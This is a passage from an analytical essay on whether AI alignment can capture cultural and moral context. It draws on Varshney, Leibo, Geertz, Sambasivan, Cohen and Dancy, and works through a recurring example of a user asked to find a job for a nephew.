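*Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2024) starts from Hindu thought, in which some duties differ from person to person. *Sādhāraṇa-dharma* is conduct that is good for everyone, such as telling the truth and not harming living beings. *Viśeṣa-dharma* is the conduct that is right for a particular person, given their station, skills, family and relationships. A soldier can believe in not harming others and still kill enemy soldiers in battle, and a doctor can believe in honesty and still lie to a patient to prevent shock.

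The doctor is a useful test, because Kazeev and Phan's limit on honesty would stop a model from telling that lie. Even if both sides agreed on all the facts, they would disagree about whether a doctor's role changes how much honesty counts, so here context is acting as a moral variable. (Whether a deeper universal rule lies behind every such exception, as the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued and Jonathan Dancy denies, is a further question.)

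Hindu tradition may not support the brother. Varshney notes that the Hindu ideal treats partiality towards one's own children as selfish, whereas the feminist ethics of care favours people with whom one has a special relationship. Hindu tradition also teaches largely through stories. Someone with a dilemma looks for a similar one in the epics and reasons by analogy, perhaps from a father and son to a teacher and student. Advice to the user might therefore be a story about another uncle and nephew rather than a general rule about nepotism.

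Varshney accuses AI companies of moral absolutism and argues that current alignment practice repeats the way colonial powers replaced the morals of the people they ruled. Companies that sell access to closed models decide what is right and don't let communities retrain the models to disagree. They start from Western moral philosophy, which mostly looks for universal answers. The firms that supply human raters make the raters apply the AI company's values or risk losing pay. AI companies also take in values only as explicit instructions, which excludes moralities that people express in stories, dance or ritual.

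The complaint about control is fair where models are closed. Varshney also gives an example of what open models allow. Jacaranda Health, which works on maternal health in East Africa, trained Meta's open model Llama 2 further on 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Swahili, then taught it to answer questions about health and farming. The charge of "absolutism" is less exact, because a universal theory can still give different answers in different situations. Consequentialism, one of the Western theories Varshney names, judges acts by their results, so it would allow the doctor to lie whenever lying did more good.

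In place of current practice, Varshney proposes an architecture built on an open base model. Engineers would work with a community's values in their original form, stories included, and turn them into small add-ons for the model. The method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a large table of weights $W$ alone and learns a correction to it:

$W' = W + BA$

The saving comes from the shapes of $B$ and $A$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, together they contain about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Varshney chose this method because a method that communities couldn't afford would be colonial in practice, even if it were open in theory.

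A public library would hold the add-ons, and communities could revise them. When a question arrived, a controller would read it and a structured description of the user's situation, then apply one add-on or a mixture. For the nephew question, it might combine an add-on on public-service ethics with another on kinship in the user's region. *Positive Alignment* describes a related design, Modular Pluralism, in which small community models connect to a general model and developers can add more of them without retraining the general one.

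The controller would be a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries options, receives a score for each result, and learns which option does best in which situation. Much of the moral difficulty then lies in deciding how to score the results. The user, the brother and the rejected applicants would rate the same advice differently, and the bandit can't learn until someone decides whose rating to use. Varshney admits there are no benchmarks for harms specific to a context. Karma, the tradition's own system of feedback, is no help either, because the texts don't usually explain how it works.

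### What the position can say about a cruel norm

Now suppose a woman from a caste that the townspeople despise already holds the job, and they expect the user to get her dismissed so that the nephew can have it. If local norms can change what is right, it seems the assistant should help.

Leibo and colleagues deny that their view is relativism. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of society as a patchwork quilt. The patches differ, but the stitching that holds them together has to be sound, and people can study it rigorously. The stitching consists of courts, legislatures, negotiations and habits of compromise. They would keep safety guardrails in the base model and require communities to respect "broader societal constraints". They also accept widely shared condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, but defend these condemnations on practical grounds, as protections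 for pluralism within systems such as liberal democracy, and not as timeless truths. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), which builds on the same theory, likewise treats norms as social technologies that change over time.

This answer works if the town is in a country that forbids caste discrimination, because the wider society overrules the town and the assistant refuses. It doesn't work if the wider society agrees with the town, and courts and legislatures upheld slavery too. *A theory of appropriateness* cites slavery to show that what people consider appropriate need not be morally good. But the four design principles are ways of getting a community's sense of the appropriate into a model, and none of them includes a test of whether that sense is good.

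The guardrails might supply such a test, but it is not settled what they should contain. *A theory of appropriateness* discusses a hypothetical extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. It concludes that there is "clearly no single answer" to whether the provider of the base model should stop this, and that the right response depends on the circumstances and the law.

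The aim of preventing destructive conflict does not protect the woman either. A town where despised people keep quiet may have very little conflict, and Leibo and colleagues list coercion among the things that can keep a society stable. They also want "collective flourishing", which would rule out the dismissal if her life counts as much as anyone else's. But the claim that it does is a moral premise, and they reject the theory that people everywhere come to value equality as part of their moral development.

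They could better reply that someone who denies that morality has a foundation outside all cultures can still refuse to tolerate cruelty. A developer could block the request because getting a woman sacked for her caste is vile, without claiming that every rational being would agree. Walzer's thin morality supports this reply, since objections to oppression recur in many societies and some people in the town probably share them. The reply answers the charge of relativism, but it also means that the developer is imposing a norm on a community that rejects it, which is what Leibo and colleagues feared from universal alignment. Kazeev and Phan at least acknowledge that their floor rules out a vast range of actual human preferences.

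The town's norm may also have less support than it seems. *A theory of appropriateness* describes how a norm can survive because the many people who dislike it fear the consequences of objecting, and how quickly it can collapse once those consequences become less severe. If the woman's neighbours are privately ashamed of how the town treats her, an assistant that learns from visible approval and disapproval will learn from the people who enforce the custom, and its advice will make the custom look more popular than it is. The paper expresses the hope that people will leave communities and apps whose norms they dislike, but it acknowledges that close ties can make leaving too hard, which is a serious limitation for someone whose job and family are in the town.

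Contextual integrity handles this case better, because dismissing a competent worker for her caste serves no purpose of an ordinary workplace. Mussgnug says that many objectionable norms rest on racism, sexism, classism or colonial legacies, and that the arrival of AI is a good occasion to reconsider them. Testing whether a norm serves an institution's purpose is less useful when that purpose is to keep castes apart.

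Varshney's reply is the least satisfactory. Varshney responds to the worry that too little absolutism leaves a model with no notion of right and wrong by saying that dismantling such "paternalistic arguments" is what decoloniality means. Varshney also criticizes the constitution that Anthropic was then using to train its Claude models, partly because it drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the woman might welcome regardless of its origins.

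Better material appears elsewhere in the paper, where Varshney acknowledges the oppression of Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy, and cites critical readings of Hindu scripture by B. R. Ambedkar, who championed their rights. The tradition therefore contains its own grounds for condemning what the town wants. But the library could hold an add-on based on Ambedkar's readings and another based on Hindu nationalism, which Varshney considers a perversion of both Hinduism and decolonial thought. Someone would have to decide which one the controller may use for a user in that town.

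## The case that culture cannot be reduced to fields or weights

Varshney's controller can pick an add-on only after it has a structured description of the user's situation, and Kazeev and Phan's model needs information about the user's goals before it can serve them. Both designs depend on putting the relevant facts about a family or a town into a form a machine can use. Researchers who take the third position doubt that this can be done. In their view, a developer who enters a culture in a data field makes the same mistake as one who scores duty to kin at 0.8, because both record something about how people behave but leave out what the behaviour means to them.

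### Winks, sheep and cockfights

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced the idea of thick description, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made it famous. *The Interpretation of Cultures* (Geertz, 1973) retells Ryle's example of two boys who quickly close their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is winking to send a friend a message in a code they both know, without the rest of the company noticing. A camera would record the same movement in both cases. A third boy wants to amuse his friends by parodying the wink and, unsure of his talent, practises first in front of a mirror. A thin description of the third boy reports only what the camera would record, the movement of his eyelid, while a thick description reports that he is rehearsing a joke about someone else's clumsy wink.

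Geertz's example is a story he heard in Morocco about events in 1912. Raiders robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. A traditional trade pact entitled Cohen to four or five times the value of his goods, so he set out with a sheikh and armed men and seized the flock of the raiders' tribe. The tribe rode out to fight, saw who the thieves were, and agreed to pay five hundred sheep in damages. French officers, who had banned such pacts, then accused Cohen of spying for rebels, jailed him and took the sheep. A clerk could file the seizure under "livestock theft", but the Berbers on both sides understood it as the start of a claim for compensation.

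Geertz's best-known case, described in *Deep play* (1972), is cockfighting in Bali, where he and his wife arrived in 1958 to study a village of about five hundred people. Men bet on which of two birds with metal spurs will kill the other. Schmer-Galunder summarizes some of what Geertz found the fights to mean: the birds stand for their owners' manhood, and the fights, which are illegal, partly defy the government's efforts to modernize the island. The betting is about loyalty and saving face more than money, so men join in at stakes that look irrational. Someone with only a record of the bets would miss these meanings and infer a taste for gambling.

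Ryle and Geertz meant slightly different things by thick description. Descombes (2002), in *A confusion of tongues*, explains that for Ryle it is a thin description with more information added, whereas for Geertz an anthropologist starts with conflicting interpretations and never has a thin description. If Ryle is right, a developer can thicken a record by adding fields such as "eyelid closed", "on purpose", "at a friend" and "in mockery". If Geertz is right, even the first field is an interpretation. A developer who records "Brother requested a referral" has already interpreted what the brother was doing when he mentioned his son over dinner. Geertz's account seems better for conversations within families, and Ryle's for facts like the number of staff at a firm.

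Geertz also criticized anthropologists who hoped to write out a culture's rules as an "ethnographic algorithm" that would let an outsider pass for a native. He argued that knowing a culture's rules is not the culture, just as the score of a Beethoven quartet is not the music. This could also be an objection to language models, but it is weaker than it seems, because the user with the nephew only needs a model that gives good advice. A model could do that without containing a culture, much as strangers can play a quartet from its score.

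### What a thick output would need

Orlowski and colleagues applied Geertz's idea to language models in 2025. They object that researchers usually define culture by nationality, ethnicity, language or answers to a values survey, and then test models on items such as where to find the Merlion, a Singapore landmark. Since nobody has said what a culturally aligned answer would be, the model and the benchmark end up defining it. They argue that more data won't solve this because culture is like a fractal, with as much detail at every scale. They want models to produce "thick outputs", responses that convey what something means to the people involved as well as getting the surface facts right.

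They set three conditions for cultural alignment, all of them necessary:

- The model needs an internal representation of the culture, limited to the setting in which people will use it.
- It must be capable of producing outputs with layers of cultural meaning.
- Each output must reflect the user's own context and intent, as the prompt and the surrounding conversation imply them.

A model could meet the first two conditions and fail the third. It might have a good deal of information about what siblings owe each other in the user's region, and be able to distinguish a casual enquiry from an attempt to call in a debt, but then explain the importance of kinship to a plainly exasperated user who wanted help saying no.

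This is why Orlowski and colleagues tie cultural alignment to individual interactions, and why they think a score of 90% on questions about culture may reveal little about depth. They are right about the score, but one model can still be better at cultural alignment than another. A doctor shows tact only in dealing with individual patients, yet hospitals can tell that some doctors are more tactful than others. Similarly, a developer could compare how often two models give answers that satisfy people who know the setting. Orlowski and colleagues recommend gathering this kind of evidence from user feedback and ethnographic study of real conversations, but they report no experiment, so whether thick outputs give people better advice is still unknown.

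*Taming Cultural Fractals*, a shorter piece by the same researchers, suggests practical steps. A developer would choose a target as narrow as Vietnamese family dynamics, collect interviews and ethnographies, and train raters to reward culturally grounded answers. But those rewards are still numbers, which training turns into changes in the weights. This version of the third position therefore rejects only numbers that nobody with knowledge of the setting has endorsed.

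The proposal also risks teaching language models to invent interpretations. Geertz warned against judging an interpretation by its coherence, since there is "nothing so coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story". A model can easily write a rich, layered account of why the brother asked that is entirely invented, and raters who don't know the family could reward it for its depth.

### Reading values off behaviour

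Schmer-Galunder identifies three distortions that arise when AI researchers turn behaviour into a measure of value for a system to maximize. First, the measure puts different kinds of thing on a single scale, although nobody can replace a close friend with another person who serves the same social function. Second, it separates an act from the relationships that give it meaning, as in the cockfight. The third distortion concerns time. The sociologist Marcel Mauss observed that people wait before returning a gift, because returning it immediately would turn it into a purchase. Suppose the brother paid for the user's schooling twenty years ago and has never mentioned it, and his silence is part of why the user feels obliged. If a system logged that payment and a request today, it would record the gift as a loan.

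Even without a common scale, the user still has to say yes or no, and either answer puts one thing ahead of another. Similarly, the self-driving car in Bontempi's example implied a weight on human life whether or not it braked. Schmer-Galunder's point still holds in a weaker form, because a user who refuses a brother to keep a job hasn't revealed a rate of exchange between the two that applies to the next choice.

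Two of the paper's other arguments are less convincing. It holds that optimization assumes more is always better, whereas courage, following Aristotle, is the right amount of risk for the occasion. But the mathematics doesn't require this assumption. A developer can write an objective that peaks in the middle, such as

$U(x) = -(x - x^*)^2$

where $x$ is how far the user goes to help the nephew and $x^*$ is the fitting amount. Going too far then scores as badly as doing too little. The hard part is finding $x^*$, which depends on the family's history, the office and the nephew. The paper also follows Norman Campbell, a theorist of measurement, in holding that people can truly measure only things that add up, which would exclude justice and love. This is too strict. Two cups of water at 40 degrees don't make a jug at 80, and thermometers work perfectly well.

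Schmer-Galunder is more persuasive about what happens once a measure becomes a target. In the eighteenth century, German foresters began to plant timber trees at precise intervals and clear away the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and it took several generations for people to see that the soil had deteriorated and that disease and storms were killing the trees. By analogy, if a company scored its assistant on "respect for family" by counting favourable mentions of relatives, the assistant would mention relatives more often without necessarily showing more respect for family. This is a good argument against careless targets, but it is less useful to someone who has to train a model, because Schmer-Galunder offers a change of outlook and expressly no roadmap.

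### What happens when a field moves to another society

The clearest evidence for the third position comes from systems much simpler than language models. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a "portability trap". Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, so the same kind of classifier predicts who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee. Researchers then treat fairness as another portable part that they can attach to any classifier. Engineers have methods for adapting a model to a new setting, but these represent the setting only as a change in $P(X, Y)$, the joint distribution of features $X$ (such as an applicant's schooling) and labels $Y$ (such as "good employee"). Selbst and colleagues think this leaves out too much. The formula can express that good employees in the new country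 went to different schools, but not that people there disagree about what makes an employee good.

Their example from US employment law shows what goes missing. Under the "80% rule", regulators suspect discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's:

$\dfrac{\text{selection rate of group A}}{\text{selection rate of group B}} < 0.8$

Researchers have turned this ratio into a general measure of bias, but in law it is only the first step in an argument. The employer may answer that the test is job-related and necessary to the business, and the applicant may reply that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less.

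India's constitution provides for reservations, which are quotas that set aside a share of places for marginalized groups. Suppose an employer fills 100 posts from 1,000 applicants, half of them from groups with reservations, and these groups win only the 30 posts set aside for them. Their selection rate is 6%, against 14% for everyone else, a ratio of 0.43. The employer has met the quota but falls well short of the 0.8 ratio in the American four-fifths rule. The two rules reflect different ideas of what an employer owes to disadvantaged groups, so a developer can't convert one into the other by changing the names of the groups.

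Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, studied such mismatches. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers, 24 of them based in India, all with 10 to 30 years' experience of working with marginalized communities or on social justice. They also analysed news reports, policy documents and AI deployments, starting from the 2009 launch of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme. Most of the examples that follow are the experts' accounts, which can show how a system fails but not how often.

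Household fields are designed for families, but hijras, members of a marginalized intersex or transgender community, may live together in one home. A model built around family units can treat them as fraudulent or miss them entirely. Even in conventional households, the head of the household, usually a man, often answered survey questions for the women, and the interviewer recorded his answers as theirs.

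Identity fields assume that each record corresponds to one person. Many apps in India identify users by phone number, although women often borrow phones and many people have several SIM cards or change numbers often. In one respondent's research on lending, women overwhelmingly took out loans in male relatives' names because they expected credit scoring to be biased against women, then repaid the loans themselves. Each entry in the borrower field was formally correct, but the lender concluded from these records that men were reliable borrowers.

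An engineer may include a name field only to tell applicants apart, but an Indian surname often indicates caste or religion, so a hiring model could use it to discriminate.

Fairness research has concentrated on race and gender, the categories that dominate American debate. An audit by race would not detect bias in a model that rejected Dalits and hired applicants from privileged castes, because it would count them all as the same race. Engineers cannot easily replace race with another field. Skin tone corresponds only loosely to Indian social groups. Researchers use location as a stand-in for race in America, where postcodes are more segregated, but many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. The meaning of a field can also change within India. One computer scientist remarked that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but makes its owner the richest person in a village.

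Better fields would fix some of this, but a correct caste field would not help a Dalit applicant whose rejection nobody will review. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adjusting a model's outputs for India could be window dressing if the people it harms have no way to complain. They describe developers who treat Indians as test subjects, and officials and media who adopt AI with too little scrutiny.

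### Whether ethical terms survive the journey

Words such as "fairness" and "privacy" can also work like fields, when a company writes one definition and its offices everywhere tick the box. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) asked what these words mean in different places. They identified 62 people who knew both AI and a particular cultural setting, and interviewed 14 of them, from 10 countries: three in Bangladesh, two each in Nigeria and New Zealand, and one each in Mexico, Kenya, the United States, Zambia, Ghana, France and Jamaica. In video calls of 45 to 60 minutes, participants defined bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context", then discussed AI's risks, its opportunities and how to govern it.

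Participants kept the familiar values but gave them different meanings. Many saw privacy as belonging to families and communities as a whole, and one complained that privacy laws recognize only the individual. They associated transparency more with trust and the ability to question decisions than with technical disclosure. One described farmers who became reluctant to share data because nobody could explain how an AI tool predicted rain. Fairness meant having access to a system and a part in designing it, since a system can treat all its users equally and still exclude everyone without a connection. Oguine and colleagues call the difference between a principle's intended meaning and its local interpretation a "translation gap".

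Farmers anywhere might want to know how an app forecasts rain, so that example mostly shows that an explanation has to suit its audience. People in rich countries also complain about unequal access. Privacy is the best candidate among these findings for a real moral difference, because it concerns who has a claim. Suppose the hiring manager asks whether the nephew's breakdown last year could recur. A consent field holds only one person's answer. If privacy belongs to the family, the nephew's "yes" isn't enough, because his parents' reputation is also at stake. The collective view could also work against the nephew, by letting his father disclose the breakdown against his wishes.

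The study is too small to establish that any of these meanings is typical of a country, and Oguine and colleagues don't claim it does. Asking people to define a value by their cultural context also encourages them to look for differences. The paper credits its clearest statement on family privacy, about Māori speakers who say "us" where others say "I", to a participant whom its table lists in Bangladesh, so there is probably an error. The interviews are good evidence that thoughtful people read these words differently, but we can infer little from them about how the readings vary by place.

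### Why a coarse field can be better than none

Oguine and colleagues cite Loukissas's book *All Data Are Local* (2019) for the view that data are embedded in a society and culture and aren't neutral inputs. Even if that is true of every field on every form, a developer still has to decide what to record, and leaving a field out has consequences too.

Caste is the best example. Many of the experts whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed complained that public data on employment, education and imprisonment were unavailable for particular groups, which makes discrimination hard to prove. Quotas depend on categories even more directly, because an employer can't reserve a post for a group without deciding who belongs to it. The category "Dalit" captures very little about a person, but several studies have found that reservations based on such categories moved resources to oppressed groups.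 Who can see a caste field also matters, because auditors can use it to detect bias and hiring managers can use it to discriminate against applicants.

Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, make a similar case for standard lists of the harms AI can cause. They call general categories "essential starting points", which communities then rework for their own use. Their example is education, where people accept more surveillance by teachers than they would accept from authorities elsewhere, but also expect a safe space in which students can make mistakes. A general entry for "privacy harm" gets a school to look for the problem, and people who know schools then have to say what would count as one. (Who may speak for a community in such a process is a separate dispute.)

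Geertz gives little support to those who would record nothing. He considered cultural analysis incomplete by nature, and mocked attempts to escape this by turning culture "into traits and counting it", in a passage that Cultural Studies Now (2017) quotes. But he also wrote that "it is not necessary to know everything in order to understand something". He said the besetting sin of interpretive work is that it tends to escape systematic assessment, leaving readers either to see the point or not. That criticism applies to an anthropologist who tells a developer that no record could ever be adequate.

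A coarse field, such as the user's town, can help an assistant. Suppose, for illustration, that seven in ten people in the town think a person must find work for a nephew. An assistant that knows this and assumes the user agrees will be wrong about three users in ten, compared with seven in ten for an assistant that knows nothing of the town and assumes everyone favours impartial hiring. An assistant that takes the town as a reason to ask one question, "Does your family expect this of you, and do you think they should?", could be right about nearly all of them.

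Mwesigwa (2025) argues in *Against 'softmaxing' culture* that researchers should begin by asking "when is culture?" rather than "what is culture?", because a fixed definition stored in a dataset tends to stereotype people. The user's town probably matters when the assistant suggests how to break bad news to an older brother, but it doesn't matter when the assistant checks whether a federal official may appoint a nephew. A tag attached to every document or prompt can't distinguish between these cases, although a model that reads the tag might.

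### What an adequate record would contain

How much detail a record needs depends on its purpose. For the Korean hiring law, a headcount of the office is enough. To advise on what the user owes the brother, an assistant needs something closer to what Geertz asked of an ethnographer, an account that distinguishes a wink from a twitch. The record should include what the brother meant by asking, or at least note that nobody knows yet.

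The failures in India suggest what else a record should include. It should say who supplied each item and whether they were speaking for themselves, which would have exposed the men answering for women. It should allow "unknown" and "does not apply", so that a Hijra household isn't treated as an error. It should give its date and the purpose it was collected for, and the people it describes should be able to correct it. None of this requires new mathematics. Older systems needed a value in every slot, but a language model can read a paragraph, including one that gives two interpretations without choosing between them.

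A thick record is also intrusive. It might contain the family's debts and the nephew's illness, and the brother never agreed to have any of it recorded. An assistant could reasonably gather such details for one conversation and discard them afterwards, but a company that stored them for every user would have built something much worse for privacy than a country field.

An adequate record for the nephew question might run to four sentences. The user works at a private firm that accepts referrals, but the user has no say in hiring. The brother paid the user's school fees and brought up his son's job at a family dinner, in front of their mother. The user thinks he wanted the favor returned, but a sister thinks he was only worried about his son. Nobody has asked the brother. Geertz thought an interpretation should keep making sense as new events occur, and later events can test the interpretations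 here. If the user offers to help the son apply elsewhere and the brother is delighted, the sister was probably right.

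## Can a universal rule with local inputs capture moral context?

Even a perfect record of the brother's request leaves the user with a decision, because someone still has to weigh what the record contains. Suppose the user does this with arithmetic, using invented numbers. Recommending the nephew scores −2 on fairness, since other people are competing for the post, and +3 on duty to kin. In a town that gives fairness a weight of 0.7 and kinship a weight of 0.3, the total is

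$0.7 \times (-2) + 0.3 \times 3 = -0.5$

and the user should decline. In a town with the opposite weights, the total is +1.5 and the user should recommend him. The verdict changes when the weight on fairness passes 0.6.

Suppose there is no open competition. The owner has asked staff for names and nobody else wants the job, so the recommendation wrongs no one and fairness scores 0. The fairness-minded town's score is now +0.9, and it approves as well.

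| | Fairness 0.7, kinship 0.3 | Fairness 0.3, kinship 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Open competition | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| No open competition | +0.9 | +2.1 |

An outsider who sees people in both towns recommending their nephews can't tell whether the towns care about different things or just have different job markets. The obvious way to find out is to ask people in both towns about the same vacancy, with the same rival applicants. If they still disagree, the towns would seem to have different weights.

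That only works if everyone accepts the scores. Someone in the kin-minded town might say that the two duties matter equally, but that a favour barely hurts the other applicants (−1.2) and letting down a brother is terrible (+4.2). Equal weights of 0.5 then give +1.5, as before. A researcher can count the applicants who lost a fair chance, but how bad that was is partly a moral question, and the answer can go into either the score or the weight. This is one reason people who believe in universal values and people who believe in local ones can both feel confirmed by the same behaviour.

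### Why notation cannot settle the dispute

It is tempting to say that the two towns really follow one rule with different inputs. They do, but only because any set of local rules can be rewritten this way. Let $f_c(a)$ be the score that the rule of place $c$ gives to act $a$. Then define

$F(a, c) = f_c(a)$

and $F$ is a single rule for the whole world, with the place as one of its inputs. The trick works for any local rules at all, including cruel ones and ones that contradict each other. It also works in reverse, since anyone who holds $c$ fixed gets the local rule back. So the claim that one universal rule with local inputs can capture moral context is true, but trivially so.

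A universal model that takes the user's location from its prompt is fairly literally an $F(a, c)$. Varshney's library of add-ons, together with the controller that chooses among them, has the same form, as does contextual integrity, where the input is the sphere of life. The number of model versions a developer ships to different countries therefore doesn't determine whether the developer is a universalist or a relativist about values.

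Supervenience, the idea that moral differences require other differences, raises a similar problem for philosophers. *Particularism and Supervenience* gives a version discussed by the philosopher Jonathan Dancy: if an object has a moral property, anything else with all the same non-moral properties must have it too. So some function maps complete descriptions of acts to verdicts. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), defenders and critics of moral principles generally agree that such a function isn't a principle. It may contain many irrelevant details, it amounts to an enormous list of alternatives, and it doesn't explain why anything is right. By that standard, a table of every country's verdict on nephews isn't a moral principle either.

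The dispute becomes real once someone restricts how context may enter the formula. Compare

$F(a, c) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(a, c)$

with

$F(a, c) = \sum_i w_i(c)\, s_i(a, c)$

where $s_i$ is the score on consideration $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. In the formula with fixed weights, a place can change only how an act scores, for example by having no open competition. In the formula with $w_i(c)$, the place also changes how much fairness or kinship counts, which makes local context a moral variable. These are different views about morality, although, as the equal-weights example showed, telling them apart requires some independent way to fix the scores.

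### Cohen's argument that principles cannot rest on facts alone

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason to expect something universal behind every local rule. *Cohen on facts and principles* (Bertram, 2003) sets out his three premises. First, whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does. Second, that explanation involves a more ultimate principle, which a person could still hold after they stopped believing the fact. Third, the chain of explanations ends at a principle that depends on no facts.

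Rossi (2015), in *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*, repeats Cohen's example that people should keep their promises because otherwise those who relied on them can't pursue their projects. That fact matters only to someone who already thinks we should help people pursue their projects, and this further principle would still hold if promises turned out to make no difference to those projects.

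Perhaps people in the kin-minded town should find work for their nephews because the town has no unemployment insurance and people have only their families to fall back on. That fact supports the custom only if people should protect their relatives from destitution. A defender of universal values would welcome this, because someone in Sweden could hold the same principle, even though the welfare state leaves a Swedish uncle with less to do.

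But a townsperson might answer, "Because everyone here expects it." This answer rests on the principle that people should do what their community expects of them. That principle too depends on no facts about the town and applies everywhere, yet what it requires depends entirely on what each town expects. Pogge (2008), in *Cohen to the Rescue!*, distinguishes facts that a principle mentions in its content from facts that must hold for the principle to apply. "Do what your community expects" mentions local facts, but it could still be a fundamental principle in Cohen's sense. If Cohen is right, people who want local norms to decide also hold a universal principle. His argument gives them no reason to drop it in favour of impartial hiring.

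One objection is that "ought" implies "can", so facts about what people can do must limit every principle. Cohen replied that anyone who rejects "one ought to do A" only because A is impossible still accepts "one ought to do A if it is possible". For example, a user with no influence at work can't get the nephew a job, but may still believe that an uncle with influence should.

Another objection, from Mandle (2009) in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, is that justification can run from particular judgements to general principles as well as the other way, as people adjust each to fit the other. Our most secure judgements concern human beings as they are, and Cohen found it "bewildering" to say what we would owe to beings who lived for only twenty-four hours. Tom Hurka replied to Mandle that this confuses explanation with discovery. Gravity explains why a ball falls, even though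 people discovered gravity by watching things fall. Ronzoni and Valentini (2008), in *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism*, similarly hold that Cohen's thesis is about the logical structure of principles, not how to justify them.

Hurka's reply seems right, but it makes the argument less useful to a developer, because knowing that some fact-free principle lies at the end of the chain doesn't help them find out which one. *Rescuing Political Theory From Fact-Insensitivity* rejects even the claim about structure, and holds that fundamental principles are only the most deeply embedded parts of a web that includes factual beliefs. Cohen challenged his opponents to give an example of a fact that supports a principle without relying on a deeper principle. A web of beliefs doesn't obviously provide one, because one belief can explain why another is relevant even when people can't separate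 the two in practice.

Rossi makes the more practical criticism. He accepts that some fact-free principles are true and interesting, but thinks they leave too much open to settle particular political judgements. The user can't work out from "Protect relatives from destitution" whether to speak to the hiring manager. Cohen left room for this by distinguishing fundamental principles from "rules of regulation", which people adopt for their effects and therefore in light of the facts. A hospital's ban on recommending relatives is a rule of regulation, as is most of what a company writes into a document like OpenAI's *Model Spec*. Kazeev and Phan's floor is one too, insofar as they defend it by its benefits. Someone could accept everything Cohen said and still let all these rules vary by country.

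### Dancy's case against fixed reasons

Bertram points out that Cohen's argument assumes moral judgement consists at least partly in applying general principles. Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, rejects that assumption. Particularism is the view that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of principles. Dancy's main argument for it is holism about reasons, the claim that the same feature can count in favour of an act in one case, against an act in another, and not at all in a third.

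Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with an example from outside ethics. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you believe a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Your belief about the drug reverses the original reason rather than outweighing it. Dancy thinks moral reasons work similarly. An act's illegality is usually a reason against it, but it can be a reason in favour when someone wants to protest against a law that intrudes on private life.

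Kinship seems to work like this too. If your nephew is applying for a job, your relationship is a reason to tell him about the vacancy, but it is a reason to recuse yourself if you sit on the interview panel. Reducing the weight on kinship from 0.7 to 0.3, or even to 0.01, does not turn a reason for involvement into a reason against it.

A slightly longer formula can do it, though. Let $k$ be 1 if the applicant is a relative and 0 if not, and let $p$ be 1 if the user is on the panel and 0 if not. Then

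$s_{\text{kin}} = 3k(1 - 2p)$

scores the user's involvement at +3 off the panel and −3 on it. Many philosophers have made this point without the algebra: reasons can change direction in ways that a rule describes. Kant arguably thought that an act's contribution to someone's happiness counts in its favour when the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise. That is a variable reason governed by a very strict principle.

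Dancy replies that if reasons can vary, any principles that happened to fit them would be "cosmic accidents". This is overstated. Kinship is usually a reason to help someone, and it counts against helping them on a panel because panels exist to compare applicants impartially. Dancy's better reply is that some conditions allow a reason to count without being reasons themselves. He calls these enabling conditions. For example, a promise gives you a reason to act, and the fact that nobody forced it out of you only allows the promise to count. In the same way, being off the panel is no reason to help anybody. A formula that includes every such condition guarantees that it contains a reason, but the formula is not itself a reason. An assistant that explains its advice needs this distinction, even if one that only gives verdicts could do without it.

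It is harder to say how many exceptions there are. The panel rule may fail in a village where every possible panel member is related to someone involved, and that exception may have exceptions of its own. Particularists doubt that anyone needs to complete the list of exceptions. The philosopher Selim Berker argues against them that if no finite rule describes how reasons combine into a verdict, it is unclear what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of anything.

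In a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, Chappell (2005) argues that people who follow known principles are easier to predict than people who judge each case afresh, and that complex societies depend on predictability. This worry matters more for a system with many users. Chappell adds that most of us are tempted to reason our way from a bad impulse to a bad act by special pleading. Principles are useful because at some point they end the discussion. A user who wants to do the favour will readily give an assistant whatever context would excuse it, and the assistant won't hear from the rejected applicants.

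This gives little support to local norms. Dancy uses "context" to mean the circumstances of a case, and a culture is at most one of them. A particularist can say that the town's expectations give the user some reason to help the nephew, but no reason to get a woman dismissed for her caste. Defenders of local norms could accept that a norm matters in some cases and not in others, but they would have to give up the idea that the town's norms are always decisive.

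### A formula in which context changes the weights

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, build context into a formula for combining moral theories. Each theory $t$ gives each action $a$ a score. Each theory also has a weight $c(t)$, called its credence, which here stands for the share of people who favour it. A contextual feature is a function $g(a, t)$ that takes a value above 0 and up to 1, with a low value where the circumstances make the theory a poor guide to that action. A context is a list of these functions. One way to apply them is to multiply:

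$c_a(t) = \alpha\, c(t) \prod_l g_l(a, t)$

where $\alpha$ rescales the results so that the weights for each action add up to 1.

One example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The left room contains insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade lasts. The right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot has time to put out the fire in only one room.

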